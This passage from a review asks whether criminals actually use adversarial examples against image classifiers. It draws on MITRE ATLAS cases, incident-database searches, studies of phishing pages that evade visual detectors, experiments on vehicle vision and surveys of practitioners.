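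A car can also check single frames for signs of tampering. The near-infrared detector of Zimmer and colleagues does this, but it checks for only one kind of alteration. Spatial memorization needs no change to the classifier, but it helps only against hiding attacks.

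## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out every attack described so far. Incident records and surveys of practitioners give some evidence of whether criminals or vandals do the same. They include many crude tricks and at least one large fraud, but no confirmed case of a criminal probing an image classifier to build an adversarial example.

### The MITRE catalogue

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues called for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, similar to the one that MITRE, a US non-profit organization, already kept for ordinary computer attacks. MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS, dates from later that year. It lists attack techniques and describes cases of their use. A recent update, described by Cunningham (2026), lets users filter the techniques by maturity, from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated"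 to "Realized", which means seen in actual attacks.

The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives its top rating to changing an input by hand through trial and error. Searching with queries, transferring examples from a substitute model, and calculating examples with full access to the target model are all rated one level lower. The ratings cover many kinds of classifier, so the top rating for manual changes does not show that the target was an image system.

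The case studies mix crimes with authorized tests. An early *Case Studies Page* for the catalogue lists 11 cases, six of which involve text, email or malware. The closest match to the attacks in earlier sections is a test by Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses. The team queried a public version of an image model and built a program that kept changing a picture, in ways too small for people to notice, until the model misclassified it. The team also attacked a Microsoft Azure service, but this was not a black-box attack because the team had the target model and its data. MITRE's red team fooled a commercial face identification service with a physical attack. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the ATLAS record, labels this attack an "Exercise".

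MITRE describes one case on the early list as an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million. The attackers hijacked a camera to get into the system and then issued fraudulent invoices. A hijacked camera lets an attacker replace the whole picture, so there is no need to find a small change that crosses a decision boundary.

The catalogue is also small. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed a case, counted only 31 cases accepted between 2020 and 2025. So few cases can show that a kind of attack has happened, but not how common it is.

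### Searching the incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm involving AI. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the database, which then held over 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a talk the following year, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

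Even a matching report may describe research. One report in the database is press coverage of the stop sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and another, Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021), covers a laboratory demonstration. The AI Incident Database (2022) later tightened its definition of an incident and moved several entries to a separate category of "issues", including one about the alleged vulnerability of Tesla's lane recognition to adversarial attacks. Anyone who counts reports without reading them could therefore mistake publicity about research for criminal attacks.

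Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched more broadly, using six databases, two of which cover computer security in general. They looked for real events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Only six cases met all four conditions. Another 27, mostly demonstrations by people with no malicious intent, met them partly, and eight had too little detail to judge.

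Two of the six cases involved pictures or video. One was the tax fraud, and in the other, a coordinated group uploaded many versions of a suicide video to TikTok, some of which got past its automatic moderation. The uploaders exploited the same general weakness that adversarial examples do, since the system missed versions that people could still recognize. But making many versions and seeing which ones stay up is much cruder than a boundary search.

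Even the total of six may be too high. In one case, attackers replaced a component of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, with malicious code. This looks like an ordinary software attack, which the researchers' conditions should have excluded.

### What phishers do to image classifiers

Phishing offers better evidence, because criminals have a strong reason to fool image classifiers and security companies keep records of the attempts. A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords, and some detectors check a screenshot of the page for copied logos and login forms.

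Apruzzese and colleagues obtained records from a commercial detector built from several image classifiers. In July 2022, it analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers examined 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the training data. The table shows the most common tricks on the 100 pages.

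| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Some pages used several tricks. A blurred logo that people recognize but a classifier misses is an adversarial example in the broad sense, though these pages showed no sign that the phishers had calculated the changes. Phishers had used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

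Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out calculated attacks. Their method also left out pages that the detector had confidently accepted as harmless, which would include the most successful attacks. The researchers judged the pages by eye, so they could have missed a change of a few brightness steps. Still, a boundary search usually ends just past the boundary, where a detector is likely to be uncertain, so these records were a sensible place to look for such a search.

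Phishers would also have found this detector hard to probe. To learn how it classified a page of theirs, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, load the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar tricks. They collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, ran them through research detectors, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no login form or no logo, so the detector had nothing to compare. Others had logos in new colours or capital letters, or logos that the detector confused with those of harmless sites. The failures show which pages get past such detectors, but they don't establish which detectors the phishers were trying to fool, because the phishers had probably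 never seen these research models.

### Between the laboratory and the road

There is no comparable collection of altered road signs made by criminals. The published work on vehicles consists largely of experiments, which Gupta and Passerone (2026) review in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. Their examples differ in how close they come to a real car:

- Some attacks used only recorded or simulated scenes. One added an object to 3D scenes and misled seven models on three datasets, using only the models' final outputs.
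- One team painted a camouflage pattern on a one-tenth scale model of a car and tested the pattern on vehicle detectors in a driving simulator.
- Others put real objects in front of a research model. A printed patch hid a car from YOLOv3, and sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80.
- One attack used patterns resembling dirt on the road to mislead automated lane centring, a feature of many cars on sale.

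The review also mentions two crashes that were not attacks, a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and one in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian.

Gupta and Passerone's conclusion that altered signs can easily deceive vehicle vision systems is fair for many research models but too strong for production cars. In the largest test on production cars, most of the altered signs failed. The shortage of tests on real systems extends beyond vehicles. Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 63% used image data but only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems.

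The amount of research on a technology can also distort the records. Tuovinen and Halunen warn that self-driving cars appear often in incident databases partly because researchers and journalists pay them so much attention.

### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can reach companies that have never published an incident. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations, mostly in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones. The researchers suggest this was because the organizations had no products such as cars or drones. The interviews are therefore better evidence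 of preparation and worry than of how often attacks happen.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but little of what they described had to do with adversarial examples.

| What the respondent described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion, meaning inputs that made a model give a wrong answer | 3 |
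| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

In one of the three evasion cases, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. In the other two, image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles led to dangerous path planning, but both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The survey therefore contains no confirmed attack on an image classifier. If both vehicle cases and all nine unclear ones were such attacks, the share would be 11 in 139, or about 8%.

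Even that figure would be hard to generalize. The researchers recruited many respondents through online communities. Only about 50 of the 139 said their organization had had models in production for at least a year, and an outsider has nothing to probe at an organization with no model in use.

The clearest description of probing comes from a respondent to the same survey, who had seen users try different comments to find out what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share what they learned. This is a black-box attack by ordinary users, but done by hand and on text rather than images.

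More recent surveys have looked at how companies use AI. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked 271 practitioners about matters such as who can access their models, to check whether the attackers that researchers imagine could exist in practice. Access matters for interpreting the low level of concern, because the most common reason for dismissing evasion in the survey by Grosse and colleagues was that an attacker could not get at the data going into the model.

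### Why missing records prove little

Many practitioners may not know what to look for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 24% of the practitioners interviewed had not heard of any of the common attacks it mentioned. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning.

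Some attacks would also be very hard for an expert to detect. MITRE notes that an attacker can check an adversarial example with very few queries or on an offline copy of the model. One such query looks to the company like any other upload. If a strip of tape on a sign made a car display the wrong speed limit, the driver would probably blame the car, and the tape would look like vandalism.

Proving intent is harder still. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that without asking the attacker, nobody can be certain whether a picture that fooled a classifier came from calculation or a good guess. Digital forensics might eventually help, but it would need records of the queries that led to the picture, and an attacker who worked on a substitute model would leave none with the victim.

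Companies may also keep an attack secret to protect their reputation. If they do report it, the report may not be in the public databases, or may be worded in a way that a search misses. Tuovinen and Halunen think all of these factors probably contributed to their low count. They also think it plausible that malicious exploitation of AI weaknesses is still uncommon.

### The case that these attacks are rare

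The absence of recorded attacks is more informative when similar events do get recorded. The phishing study found crude tricks on 100 of 4,600 pages, and the incident databases include coordinated uploads and a camera hijack. If calculated attacks on image classifiers were common, some should probably have appeared in these sources too, though they would be harder to recognize.

Cost is one likely reason these attacks are rare. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common trace, not calculating an adversarial example. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) compares costs in a simplified model and concludes that adversarial attacks are less probable in most business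 settings.

Unreliable feedback also makes black-box attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam as four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the last examines content such as pictures. An attacker who sends thousands of similar images may be blocked before any reach the image classifier, and usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The same picture can also get different responses at different times. A boundary search would work badly against such a system because it depends on knowing that the label changed because the picture did.

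A 2021 contest shows that attackers can use skill in place of queries. Contestants had to edit the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but fooled seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, had planned to copy the detectors, but the ranking rewarded using few queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They needed 320 queries and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries but finished in 12 days. Another team also fooled every detector, with 9,982 queries that were probably automated and took little human effort. The best method depends on whether the attacker is short of queries, time or expertise, and probing would suit an attacker with many queries and little expertise.

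Effort is a weaker explanation for the lack of known real-world attacks when the attack needs no queries, such as that of Nie and colleagues, which took only minutes per picture. The lack of known attacks of this kind is more likely to reflect a lack of profitable uses, or of ways to detect them, than the computation required.

Simpler sabotage is also more effective against road signs. Removing or covering a stop sign affects human drivers as well as cars of every make. An adversarial sticker may work on only one model of car, and the driver can still read the sign.
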